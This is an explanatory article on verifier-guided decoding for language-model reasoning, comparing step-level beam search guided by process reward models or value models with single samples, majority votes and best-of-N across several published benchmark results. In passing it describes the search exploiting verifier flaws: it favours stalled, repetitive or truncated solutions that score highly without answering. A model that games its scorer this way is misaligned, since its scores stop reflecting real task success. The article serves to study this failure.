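# When verifier-guided decoding does worse than unguided sampling

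## How a verifier guides decoding, and what it is compared with

Verifier-guided decoding uses a second model to get better answers from a language model. Decoding turns a language model's probabilities into text. The language model, called the *generator*, writes a solution piece by piece. A second, learned model, called the *verifier*, scores the partial solutions as they appear, and the scores determine which ones the generator continues. Researchers have tried the method mostly on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer and an early mistake usually makes the later steps wrong.

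Verifier-guided decoding often raises accuracy, but in a number of measured cases it did worse than unguided sampling, and occasionally worse than a single unguided sample. Whether a result counts as a loss depends on the baseline, so the method and its baselines need exact definitions first.

### Steps, prefixes and verifiers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a probability distribution, so the same question yields different solutions on different runs. Guided decoding works with a larger unit, the *step*, usually a line or a short paragraph. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their generator to put each step on its own line. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, split the text afterwards, using rules that detect paragraph breaks, numbered lists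 and words such as "therefore". A *prefix* is a partial solution, made up of the question and every step so far.

A *process reward model* (PRM) is a verifier trained to score each step, usually for correctness. Large-scale PRM training began with Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, who paid people to mark each step of a solution positive, negative or neutral (neutral covered steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful). Their dataset, PRM800K, holds 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The researchers used labels only up to the first wrong step of a solution. They also steered labellers towards solutions that the current PRM had scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each.

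Because human labels are expensive, *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with rollouts. A model finishes the solution eight times from the step being labeled, and a program compares the eight answers with the known one. If three of the eight are right, "hard" estimation gives the step a label of 1, because at least one continuation succeeded, while "soft" estimation gives it 3/8. Both labels measure that model's chance of success from that step, so a wrong step will get a good label if the model tends to repair it later.

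A *value model* is a verifier trained to estimate the probability that a prefix will end in a correct answer. It can learn this without step labels. In *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) sampled many solutions per question, labelled each one 1 or 0 by its final answer, and copied that label onto every step of the solution. They then trained the model to minimise the squared difference between its score and the label. If three of ten training solutions that share a prefix end correctly, the score with the smallest squared error is the average label, 0.3, which is the observed success rate from that prefix. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) estimates the same probability by training a classifier of outcomes. In practice a long prefix rarely occurs twice in the training data, so the accuracy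 of the model's estimates depends on how well it generalises from similar prefixes.

A step can be correct and still have low value. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Given 1, 2, 3 and 4, the step "4 − 3 = 1" is true, but the remaining numbers (1, 1 and 2) cannot make 24. Yu, Gao and Wang compared labels for correctness alone with labels that also required a step to contribute to the right answer. The two sets agreed in 56.9% of cases in the Game of 24 and 98.6% in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, so the choice of verifier type matters less on word problems than one might expect. The names for verifier types are also used loosely. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained a PRM on rollouts and point out that its step scores are value estimates.

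### Step-level beam search on a small problem

*Guided search* is any decoding in which verifier scores decide, during writing, which prefixes continue. The commonest form is *step-level beam search*, which keeps the *b* highest-scoring prefixes at each step and drops the rest. As Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, set it out, the procedure runs like this:

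1. The generator writes *K* alternative first steps.
2. The verifier scores each of the *K* prefixes.
3. The search keeps the *b* prefixes with the highest scores and deletes the others.
4. The generator writes *K*/*b* continuations of each survivor, which makes *K* prefixes again.
5. Lines 2 to 4 repeat until all *b* survivors are complete or the search hits a limit on the number of steps.

This example uses *b* = 2 and *K* = 4. Pencils come in boxes of 12. Mia buys 3 boxes, gives 8 pencils to her brother and divides the rest equally among 4 friends. How many pencils does each friend get? The answer is 7. The scores below are invented.

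| Round | Candidate | Correct so far? | Score | Kept? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A: 3 × 12 = 36 pencils | yes | 0.90 | yes |
| 1 | B: let each friend get n; then 4n + 8 = 3 × 12 | yes | 0.61 | no |
| 1 | C: 3 × 12 = 32 pencils | no | 0.70 | yes |
| 1 | D: 12 − 8 = 4 pencils are left | no | 0.15 | no |
| 2 | A, then 36 − 8 = 28 are left | yes | 0.88 | yes |
| 2 | A, then 36 ÷ 4 = 9 each | no | 0.52 | no |
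| 2 | C, then 32 − 8 = 24 are left | no | 0.71 | yes |
| 2 | C, then 32 ÷ 4 = 8 each | no | 0.30 | no |
| 3 | A, 28 left, then 28 ÷ 4 = 7; answer 7 | yes | 0.93 | yes |
| 3 | A, 28 left, then 28 ÷ 4 = 6; answer 6 | no | 0.40 | no |
| 3 | C, 24 left, then 24 ÷ 4 = 6; answer 6 | no | 0.64 | yes |
| 3 | C, 24 left, then 24 − 4 = 20; answer 20 | no | 0.10 | no |

The search ends with two finished solutions, one with the answer 7 and the other with the answer 6. If it returns the higher-scoring one, its answer is correct.

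In the first round, though, the search dropped prefix B, which was correct, and kept prefix C, which contains a multiplication error. This did no harm because A was also kept. If the verifier had given A 0.60 and D 0.65, both remaining prefixes would have been wrong. This kind of search never goes back to a deleted prefix, so it could then have reached a correct solution only if the generator corrected the mistake in a later step.

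Round 2 also shows two uses of the scores, which *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) distinguishes. One is to rank continuations of the same prefix (28 left against 9 each). The other is to rank prefixes that have little in common (28 left against 24 left, from different first lines). The second use requires a score of 0.7 to mean the same thing on every line of reasoning.

Implementations differ in ways that matter when reading results. Snell and colleagues use "beam width" for the number of continuations per survivor, while others use it for the number of survivors. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) rank prefixes by the score of the newest step alone and give each of *k* survivors *k* continuations. At *k* = 1, their search generates only one continuation at each step, so it is equivalent to a single unguided sample and is a convenient baseline. The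 experiments in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still use the basic design, keeping four prefixes and generating 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each.

Verifier guidance is expected to help because errors propagate. A free-running generator that multiplies 3 by 12 and gets 32 will usually carry on to a confident wrong answer, wasting every token after the mistake. If a verifier catches the mistake, the search can abandon the bad start early and use the remaining compute on a better one. In the Game of 24, Yu, Gao and Wang's generator solved 11% of puzzles when it always took the most likely next token, 11.7% when it voted over 100 samples, and 78.7% with guided search using 20 candidates per step.

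Only part of that gain came from guiding. The same generator solved 65.3% when it wrote 20 complete solutions and a verifier picked one at the end. With 100 solutions, picking at the end solved 95.3% and guiding solved 98.3%. The improvement from guiding looks large compared with sampling without a verifier, but modest compared with using the verifier only at the end.

### The unguided baselines

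*Plain sampling* means drawing whole solutions from the generator without a verifier. The three usual ways of scoring it give baselines that differ greatly in how hard they are to beat.

The easiest baseline to beat is *one sample*, where the generator writes one solution and its answer is used. A *majority vote*, also called self-consistency, samples several solutions and returns the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning agree on their answer more often than incorrect ones do. With 40 samples per question, majority voting raised the language model PaLM-540B's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method needs no training or second model, but it does need answers that a program can compare, so it does not directly apply to essays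 or proofs.

*Coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one sampled solution is correct. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) estimates it by drawing a large pool of samples for each problem and calculating how often a smaller random subset would contain a correct one. If 2 of 10 samples are correct, 56 of the 120 ways to pick 3 samples contain no correct solution, so the coverage for 3 samples is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

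Coverage equals accuracy only if something else can pick out the correct solution. A proof checker can do this for formal proofs, and a test suite can do it for programs. No such check is available when a model answers an ordinary mathematics problem, and the gap between coverage and accuracy is large. On MATH problems, Brown and colleagues found that the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from majority voting or a reward model was from 40.50% to 41.41%. With 10,000 samples, the model produced a correct answer to nearly every problem, but both methods failed to select one for more than half of the problems.

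Suppose plain sampling produces five solutions to the pencil problem, with answers 6, 6, 7, 9 and 6. Only 7 is correct, so one sample drawn at random from these is right a fifth of the time. The majority vote returns 6, which is wrong. The problem counts as solved under coverage because one of the five samples is right. A guided search that returns 7 beats the vote but only ties on coverage, and comparing its single answer with the coverage of five samples would be unfair. Yu, Li and Wang avoid this mismatch by measuring coverage for both methods, comparing all *b* finished solutions from the search with *b* plain samples.

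*Best-of-N* is intermediate between plain sampling and guided search. The generator writes *N* whole solutions without guidance, then the verifier scores them and the highest-scoring one is returned. A verifier error can therefore spoil the final choice but not change what the generator writes. To rank whole solutions with a PRM, one has to combine each solution's step scores into a single score. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, Wang, Li and colleagues take the lowest, and Snell and colleagues use the last step's score. For step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, these rules give 0.68, 0.8 and 0.95. Another intermediate method, the weighted vote, adds up the verifier's scores for each distinct answer and returns the answer with the largest total. Comparing guided search with best-of-N or a weighted vote under the same verifier isolates the effect of using the verifier before solutions are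 finished, which a comparison with a single sample cannot do.

### Equal budgets

A comparison must also set how much sampling the baseline is allowed. The simplest rule, which Yu, Li and Wang use, is to give both methods the same number of finished solutions. In their main comparison, the search generates eight continuations of each surviving prefix at every step, so the generator writes roughly eight times as much text per finished solution as it does in plain sampling. This rule favors the search, so if the search still loses, the reason cannot be that sampling generated more text.

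Snell and colleagues come closer to matching generated text. They set a search with *N* candidates at each step against *N* complete samples, and they charge extra for search variants that write ahead before scoring. Their budget counts generations, and the verifier's own work is free. The strictest rule is to match total compute with the verifier included. Fadeeva and colleagues estimate this as twice the number of tokens processed times the combined number of parameters of the models that process them. Their generator, Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B Instruct, has 1.5 billion parameters and their PRM has 7 billion, so scoring a token costs almost five times as much as writing it. Their results on MATH show how far the different counts diverge (a TFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations):

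| Method | Finished solutions | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | TFLOPs per problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sample | 1 | 70.6% | 587 | 2.1 |
| Majority vote | 5 | 75.2% | 2,928 | 9.1 |
| Majority vote | 25 | 76.5% | 14,778 | 44.6 |
| Weighted vote | 25 | 80.5% | 14,791 | 253.1 |
| Step-level beam search | 5 | 77.4% | 19,837 | 338.9 |

Beam search scores 6.8 percentage points higher than a single sample and 2.2 points higher than a vote over the same number of finished solutions. It scores only 0.9 points higher than a vote over 25 samples, which uses about three quarters as many tokens as beam search. The weighted vote, which uses the same PRM only after the solutions are finished, scores 3.1 points higher than beam search and takes less compute by both measures.

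One beam search uses as much compute as a majority vote over some 190 samples. Even a vote that large might not catch up with beam search, because the gains from voting level off. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, saw no further benefit beyond about 128 solutions. The order of the rows also doesn't hold everywhere. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, ran well-known strategies on eight open models under identical conditions and found that none was always best.

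Singhi and colleagues also found that counting the verifier's compute reverses its advantage over majority voting. They studied best-of-N with a verifier that writes out its own check of each solution, up to 32 times, and averages the results. With equal numbers of solutions, the verifier beats the majority vote, and it matches the vote with a quarter as many. But each check is about twice as long as a solution, so one solution with 32 checks takes about as much compute as 65 solutions without any. Measured by total compute, the verifier needed 8 times as much as the vote to match it, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%. A PRM needs far less compute because it scores every step of a solution in a single pass, so those multiples do not apply to guided search with a PRM.

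## How far guided search has fallen below plain sampling

Fadeeva and colleagues tested step-level beam search on five benchmarks. Averaged over all five, the search scored slightly lower than a single unguided sample, although on MATH it beat both a single sample and a majority vote over five samples.

The generator was again Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B Instruct, and the verifier was the 7-billion-parameter PRM. The benchmarks were MATH, OlympiadBench (harder competition mathematics), ScienceQA (school-level multiple-choice questions), CommonsenseQA (everyday questions with five options) and Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, with two options). At each step the search kept five prefixes and generated five continuations of each. It ranked prefixes by the product of their step scores and returned the answer of the highest-scoring finished solution. The table gives the percentage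 of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench | ScienceQA | CommonsenseQA | Knights and Knaves | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sample | 70.6 | 33.6 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 44.2 | 47.9 |
| Majority vote, 5 samples | 75.2 | 35.4 | 59.0 | 40.9 | 54.6 | 53.0 |
| Majority vote, 25 samples | 76.5 | 38.7 | 63.4 | 46.6 | 56.0 | 56.2 |
| Weighted vote, 25 samples | 80.5 | 43.6 | 67.0 | 49.8 | 56.2 | 59.4 |
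| Beam search on step scores | 77.4 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 38.0 | 46.0 |
| The same search, then a vote over its 5 solutions | 78.4 | 41.1 | 62.1 | 46.7 | 56.6 | 57.0 |
| Beam search on a value model | 80.1 | 43.8 | 64.8 | 49.9 | 55.0 | 58.7 |

Compared with a single sample, beam search guided by step scores gained 6.8 points on MATH and 4.9 on OlympiadBench. It lost 11.2 points on ScienceQA, 4.0 on CommonsenseQA and 6.2 on Knights and Knaves.

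The average loss of 1.9 points is less reliable than the losses on individual benchmarks because it gives the 100 logic puzzles as much weight as the 675 OlympiadBench problems. If every problem counts equally, the two methods nearly tie, with 47.5% for one sample and 46.8% for the search. The 7-point average loss to a vote over five samples and the drop on ScienceQA are much harder to dismiss.

### The score and the final choice

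Changing only the score removed the loss. Fadeeva and colleagues turned the same PRM into a value model by retraining its last four layers on soft labels from ten rollouts per prefix. Beam search with this value model averaged 58.7%, 12.7 points above beam search with step scores and 2.5 points above a vote over 25 samples. So keeping the top five prefixes at each step is not harmful in itself.

One OlympiadBench problem shows how step scores can mislead a search. The problem defines a sequence in which each term is twice the previous one plus 1. It then raises 2 to the power of each term, subtracts 1, and asks how many of the resulting numbers, counting from the start, can all be prime. The answer is 2, and proving it requires a divisibility argument. The search guided by step scores wrote out the terms instead. By its eleventh step it had reached the twenty-first term and had not begun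 the argument. Every line was true, and the PRM scored nearly all of them 1.000. A correct four-step proof, found by a different decoding method, scored 0.90, 0.94, 0.94 and 0.99. The product of those scores is 0.79, so a search that ranks by the product places the list of terms above the proof.

Token counts suggest that such stalling was common. The search generates 25 candidates at every step, so with solutions of normal length it would generate about as many tokens as 25 plain samples. On MATH, the search guided by step scores generated about a third more than that, while the search guided by the value model generated about a sixth less, at 12,337 tokens per problem.

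Other ways of using the step scores did not help much. Ranking prefixes by their lowest step score gave an average of 45.8%, and ranking by the mean gave 46.7%. Multiplying the step scores by the value model's estimate gave 53.6%, which is better than step scores alone but worse than the value model alone.

How the search picks its answer also matters. When Fadeeva and colleagues took a majority vote over the five solutions that the step-score search had finished, the average rose from 46.0% to 57.0%, above a vote over 25 plain samples. On ScienceQA it rose from 44.8% to 62.1%. The pruned set of solutions was therefore good enough to beat plain sampling, and most of the loss came from returning the highest-scoring solution. One possible reason is that a stalled solution can have the top score without containing a usable answer, but in a vote the other four solutions outvote it.

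### Other generators and a smaller verifier

Fadeeva and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other small generators and the same 7-billion-parameter PRM. These are the averages over the five benchmarks:

| Generator | One sample | Vote, 5 samples | Vote, 25 samples | Beam search, step scores | Beam search, value model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B Instruct | 47.9 | 53.0 | 56.2 | 46.0 | 58.7 |
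| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 34.1 | 42.9 | 54.2 | 35.9 | 55.2 |
| Gemma3 4B Instruct | 58.8 | 64.7 | 67.0 | 65.7 | 67.0 |

With Llama, beam search on step scores scored slightly higher than one sample but 7 points lower than a vote over five. On Knights and Knaves, it scored 14.0%, against 29.0% for one sample. Random guessing between two options would get about half the puzzles right, so many of these searches probably ended without a usable answer. A vote over the search's five solutions scored 54.4%. The search generated 42,567 tokens per MATH problem, against 15,288 for 25 plain samples, so stalling may have been worse than with Qwen.

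With Gemma, the search beat one sample on every benchmark, and on average it beat the vote over five samples by a point. The split between subjects was the reverse of Qwen's. The search scored lower than the vote on MATH (73.3% against 74.7%) and OlympiadBench (33.4% against 36.7%) but higher on ScienceQA (80.6% against 75.1%). Gemma's results don't fit the explanation that Qwen's losses outside mathematics came from the PRM's training, which was in mathematics.

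A further test paired the Qwen generator with ReProbe, a verifier of about 20 million parameters that reads the generator's internal activations. On CommonsenseQA, step-score search got 19.2%, about the same as random guessing among five options, while one sample got 29.8%. Switching to a value model helped little this time. Search guided by ReProbe's value estimates averaged 42.6%, compared with 42.1% for one sample and 50.8% for a vote over five samples. One sample from the same generator averaged 47.9% in the main experiment, so figures from the two experiments are not directly comparable.

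### Larger budgets

Beam search can lose accuracy when given more compute, which should not happen if the search is sound. Fadeeva and colleagues tested this on 100 problems each from MATH, OlympiadBench and ScienceQA. They raised the number of prefixes kept and the number of continuations per prefix together from 1 to 8, so the largest search compared 64 candidates at every step. On MATH, beam search stayed competitive throughout. On OlympiadBench, its accuracy began to fall at about five prefixes with five continuations each, and on ScienceQA, the accuracy of the step-score version began to fall at about three of each. Voting was more stable. These turning points are approximate, because each problem counts for one percentage point of accuracy.

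Snell and colleagues had seen a similar decline in 2024 with an older Google model, PaLM 2-S\*, on MATH. With small budgets, beam search clearly beat the baseline, a weighted vote under the same PRM that they treat as a form of best-of-N. As the budget grew towards 256 generations, beam search's lead shrank and it often fell below the baseline. Because both methods used the verifier, the result compares two ways of using it and does not show a loss to unguided sampling.

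To find the source of the decline, they sorted the test questions into five groups by how often a single sample was right, estimated from 2,048 samples per question. On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget rose, while best-of-N did not. Beam search was consistently better on the third and fourth groups, and neither method made much progress on the hardest group.

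Their explanation is that the verifier is already mostly right about easy questions, so searching harder mainly amplifies whatever irrelevant features it has learned to reward. They found high-scoring solutions that ended in repetitive, nearly empty steps, and others that the search had cut down to one or two steps. On hard questions the generator rarely finds a correct solution unaided, so guidance can help more. Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget, even though it writes up to three further steps before scoring a prefix, which should make its estimate of the prefix's value more accurate. Part of the reason is that looking three steps ahead counts as four times as many generations.

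### Easy and hard questions

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, measured the effect of difficulty against a majority vote. They drew ten samples per question from the generator. Questions that it got right more than eight times formed the easiest level, and questions that it got right once or never formed the hardest. Their most detailed figures are for best-of-N, not for guided search. This table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B on 500 MATH problems, with 128 samples per question and a PRM called Skywork-o1:

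| Difficulty level | Questions | Majority vote | Best-of-128 with the PRM | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (easiest) | 163 | 98.8% | 88.3% | −10.5 |
| 2 | 83 | 98.8% | 71.1% | −27.7 |
| 3 | 56 | 80.4% | 78.6% | −1.8 |
| 4 | 65 | 49.2% | 53.8% | +4.6 |
| 5 (hardest) | 133 | 5.3% | 21.8% | +16.5 |
| All | 500 | 65.4% | 62.2% | −3.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that reward models hurt performance on simple questions, but some of this pattern follows automatically from how they sorted the questions. If more than eight of ten samples are right, a vote will almost always be right, so any other method can only tie or lose. The opposite happens on the hardest level, where the vote is almost always wrong and other methods can only match or beat it.

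They also sorted the questions by MATH's own difficulty labels, which do not depend on the generator, and found a weaker form of the same pattern. From the easiest label to the hardest, the vote scored 93%, 80%, 76%, 61% and 37%, while best-of-N with the PRM scored 79%, 71%, 71%, 60% and 46%. The loss on easy MATH problems is therefore real, though smaller at the second level than the first table suggests.

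The loss on easier questions is less general than the paper's conclusion implies. On GSM8K, the same PRM lost only 1.4 points on the easiest level and gained on all the others, finishing 4.6 points ahead of the vote overall. On OlympiadBench, it did not lose points on any level. A verifier that scores only whole solutions lost points on easier questions in both datasets, but the largest of those losses, 20 points on the second level of OlympiadBench, is based on just 15 questions.

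Li and colleagues tested guided search on 200 MATH questions using Monte Carlo tree search, which can return to earlier prefixes and expand them again. Returning the highest-scoring path gave lower accuracy than a plain majority vote on the two easiest levels. Taking a vote over the paths in the tree instead did better on easy questions but worse on hard ones, where the right answer is usually in the minority. The gain on easy questions fits the results of Fadeeva and colleagues, where letting the solutions vote recovered much of the lost accuracy.

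They also compared whole methods on mixed sets of questions, giving the vote and best-of-N 32 samples each:

| Generator and benchmark | One sample | Majority vote | Best-of-N, PRM | Beam search, PRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 78% | 83% | 87% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 46% | 64% | 61% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, OlympiadBench | 24% | 31% | 34% | 34% |
| Llama3.1-8B, GSM8K | 85% | 91% | 95% | 94% |
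| Llama3.1-8B, MATH | 38% | 57% | 62% | 56% |
| Llama3.1-8B, OlympiadBench | 11% | 16% | 23% | 15% |

Beam search beat a single sample in all six rows. With Qwen it also beat the vote every time. With Llama it scored one point below the vote on both MATH and OlympiadBench, and 6 and 8 points below best-of-N, respectively. The one-point gaps mean little, because five repeats of the Qwen beam search on MATH ranged from 65% to 72%. The largest loss to a vote came from tree search guided by a whole-solution verifier. It scored 43% with Llama on MATH, which was 14 points below the vote and 5 above a single sample.

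### How well documented each loss is

Losses to a single sample are uncommon when the verifier is a PRM and the task is mathematics. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, beam search that kept four candidates at each step and scored them with a PRM gained between 3.4 and 8.9 points over one sample on three generators. It lost, by up to 5.4 points, only when the score was perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the generator and requires no learned verifier. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested a search that generates eight candidates per step and keeps one. On seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 57.4% with one sample, 63.5% with a 7-billion-parameter PRM and 66.6% with a 72-billion-parameter one. With a weaker verifier, the PRM from *Math-Shepherd*, the same kind of search raised the same generator's average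 from 41.0% to only 42.8% on the six benchmarks in *R-PRM* (2025), and on one of the six it fell from 38.6% to 36.5%.

Outside mathematics, the evidence that guided search can do worse than a single sample comes mainly from Fadeeva and colleagues, who used small generators. *ThinkBooster* (Smirnov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a counterexample from a much larger model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. With PRM-guided beam search, its accuracy rose from 70.3% to 73.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 83.5% to 87.8% on the programming benchmark HumanEval+.

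There is more evidence that guided search can lose to a majority vote. It did so with two of the three generators that Fadeeva and colleagues paired with the large PRM, and in the tree searches of Li and colleagues. Smirnov and colleagues also report that beam search often does worse than voting despite using much more compute, although beam search with a PRM reached the highest accuracy of any method on their mathematics benchmarks. Their general finding covers several kinds of score, including the generator's own uncertainty, so it is not specific to learned verifiers. It is also not fully independent of the results from Fadeeva and colleagues, who ran their experiments with the ThinkBooster software, and the two teams overlap.

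Guided search's best-documented loss is to methods that use the verifier only on finished solutions. Snell and colleagues found this loss at large budgets, and Li and colleagues found it with Llama. Fadeeva and colleagues reported that, for Qwen, a weighted vote over 25 samples beat step-score beam search on all five benchmarks. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) treat the loss to best-of-N as an established problem and cite three earlier papers that report it. With the generator and PRM fixed, they improved PRM-guided search by 17–35% on average by changing only the rule for choosing which prefixes to keep. The loss has exceptions, such as Qwen2.5-3B on MATH, where beam search beat best-of-N by 12 points.

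## Picking the highest of many uncertain scores

Fadeeva et al. and Snell et al. both found that guided search lost accuracy as its budget grew. One proposed cause is selecting candidates by their scores. A verifier's score reflects both quality and error, so a candidate can rank first because it is good or because the verifier overrated it. The largest error among the candidates tends to grow as the search compares more of them.

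Among equally good items, the one with the largest upward error gets the highest score. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, derives both the winner's curse in auctions and the overestimate in best-of-N from this rule. With sixteen equally good candidates, the top score is too high by an average of 1.77 standard deviations of the noise.

Showing that selection inflates scores does not show that it lowers accuracy, because an inflated score can still belong to a good choice. Suppose that each score is the sum of quality and noise, which are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of sixteen scores is then, on average, about 2.5 above the mean score. Quality and noise each contribute half of that gap, so the chosen candidate is about 1.25 better than average, and its score overrates it by about 1.25.

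### A proposed limit on the number of candidates

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* argues that the inflation lowers accuracy once the pool exceeds a certain size. It models a single selection from *n* candidates, only one of which is correct. Each score is the candidate's true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The correct candidate's true quality is Δ higher than that of each wrong candidate.

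The noise in the correct candidate's score averages zero, but among the *n* − 1 wrong candidates only the largest noise draw matters. The chance that a normal draw exceeds *t* standard deviations shrinks roughly like exp(−*t*²/2). The largest of *n* − 1 draws should therefore be near the *t* at which that chance is 1/(*n* − 1), which is *t* = √(2 log(*n* − 1)), where log is the natural logarithm. Noise therefore raises the best wrong candidate's score by about σ√(2 log(*n* − 1)).

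On average, the correct candidate outscores the best wrong one only if Δ is larger than that bonus. Squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives the proposed limit on the pool:

*n* = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

The paper's beam search compares *n* = *k*² candidates at width *k*, so the widest useful beam is the square root of the limit on *n*, rounded down. The last column below comes from a separate calculation within the same model.

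| Δ/σ | Limit on candidates | Widest beam | Chance that the correct candidate scores highest among 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 | 59% |
| 3 | 91 | 9 | 87% |

The limit on beam width is very sensitive to the quality of the scores. A beam of width 4 needs Δ/σ of at least 2.33, and raising Δ/σ to 3 would allow a beam of width 9.

The limit is also stricter than necessary under the model, because the square-root formula overstates the bonus in small pools. For 15 wrong candidates, the formula gives 2.33σ, while the exact average is 1.74σ. With exact values, the break-even pool for Δ = 2σ grows from 8 candidates to about 28. Dalal and colleagues call the limit conservative because a beam that keeps *k* prefixes loses the correct one only when at least *k* wrong ones outscore it, and because real pools often hold several correct candidates. They conclude that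 search may still help beyond the limit, but in their abstract they claim more strongly that it degrades performance there.

### The experiment with beams of width 1 to 4

Dalal and colleagues ran beam search on the 5,975 questions of MR-BEN, a benchmark covering ten subjects in mathematics, science, medicine and logic. They used three generators with 7 to 8 billion parameters each and ranked prefixes either by perplexity (lower is better) or by the PRM from *Math-Shepherd*. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with standard errors across subjects and three repeats.

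| Score | Generator | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 ± 1.0 | 71.1 ± 1.0 | 71.2 ± 1.1 | 71.4 ± 1.5 |
| Perplexity | Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 ± 1.3 | 58.4 ± 1.5 | 58.5 ± 2.1 | 54.3 ± 3.4 |
| Perplexity | Mistral-7B | 42.4 ± 1.6 | 42.0 ± 1.7 | 41.0 ± 2.1 | 38.5 ± 2.7 |
| PRM | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 ± 1.2 | 73.8 ± 1.3 | 73.9 ± 1.4 | 75.1 ± 1.3 |
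| PRM | Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2 ± 1.7 | 63.4 ± 1.8 | 64.7 ± 1.8 | 65.4 ± 2.4 |
| PRM | Mistral-7B | 42.3 ± 2.7 | 50.8 ± 3.3 | 47.9 ± 3.6 | 51.2 ± 3.7 |

Compared with the single unguided sample (width 1), the losses under perplexity are less certain than the gains under the PRM. Llama's drop at width 4 is about 1.5 times the combined standard error of the two figures, and Mistral's is about 1.2 times. Each of the three gains is about twice its combined standard error. These ratios are rough because the same questions appear at every width, so a paired comparison could be more precise.

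Under the PRM, all three generators did best at the widest beam, although Mistral dipped at width 3 before recovering at width 4. The experiment included no wider beams because one subject with one random seed already took about a week on one A100 graphics processor. It therefore does not show a learned verifier making search worse, or identify the width at which that might begin.

These results don't test the formula either. Dalal and colleagues say that Δ and σ are not directly observable, and they did not estimate them. Instead, they inferred from the accuracy figures that the width limit was 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the PRM. Any theory in which better scores make search more useful would fit the results equally well.

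They also examined individual selections by Mistral on high-school biology. Perplexity-guided search at width 4 scored 59.7% there, and a single sample scored 63.0%. On one question, the search chose a wrong path over the correct one by a margin of 0.009. On 25 questions that the single sample got right and the search got wrong, the search's path consistently had the better perplexity score. A search that selects for a score will usually finish with a better score, even on questions it gets right, so we can't tell from this pattern whether the errors came from random noise or a steady preference for fluent text.

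Dalal and colleagues propose checks to run before widening a beam. One measures the margin between the two highest scores at each selection. In the biology runs, 44.3% of 2,770 selections had a margin below 0.1, which they interpret as close to a coin flip. This check needs no answer key, but two correct steps that differ only in wording would also have almost equal scores. Another check compares width 2 with width 1 in a pilot run on a small set of questions. Where the answers are known, the gap between the scores of correct and incorrect candidates also gives an estimate of Δ/σ.

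They recommend improving the scorer before widening the beam. They also suggest subtracting the estimated amount that luck added to the winning score, but they have not tried this. Subtracting the same amount from every candidate in a pool would not change the ranking, so the correction could matter only when a search compares winners from pools of different sizes.

### Equal noise still leaves selection better than chance

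Unguided sampling corresponds to a random draw from the pool, which is right 1/*n* of the time when one of *n* candidates is correct. For *n* = 16, that is about 6%. If Δ = σ, the correct candidate has the highest score about 26% of the time. (This figure is the chance that one wrong candidate scores below a given value, raised to the 15th power and averaged over the scores the correct candidate might get.) Selecting the highest score is therefore still about four times as accurate as a random draw, even though the pool is six times the proposed limit.

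This holds for any pool size and any level of noise. If Δ were zero, all candidates would be alike and each would win 1/*n* of the time. Raising the correct candidate's score by Δ can only make it win more often. The luck bonus makes it likely that *some* wrong candidate wins, but a random draw would usually pick a wrong candidate too.

Accuracy falls in this model as the pool grows, but only because every added candidate is wrong. A generator that is right 25% of the time also adds correct candidates. The following table compares the two assumptions, with Δ = σ throughout. In the last two columns, each candidate has a 25% chance of being correct, so a random pick is right 25% of the time at any pool size.

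| Candidates (beam width) | One correct: random pick | One correct: top score | 25% correct: top score, equal noise | 25% correct: top score, wrong candidates twice as noisy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 (2) | 25% | 55% | 45% | 32% |
| 16 (4) | 6% | 26% | 64% | 18% |
| 64 (8) | 2% | 11% | 77% | 5% |

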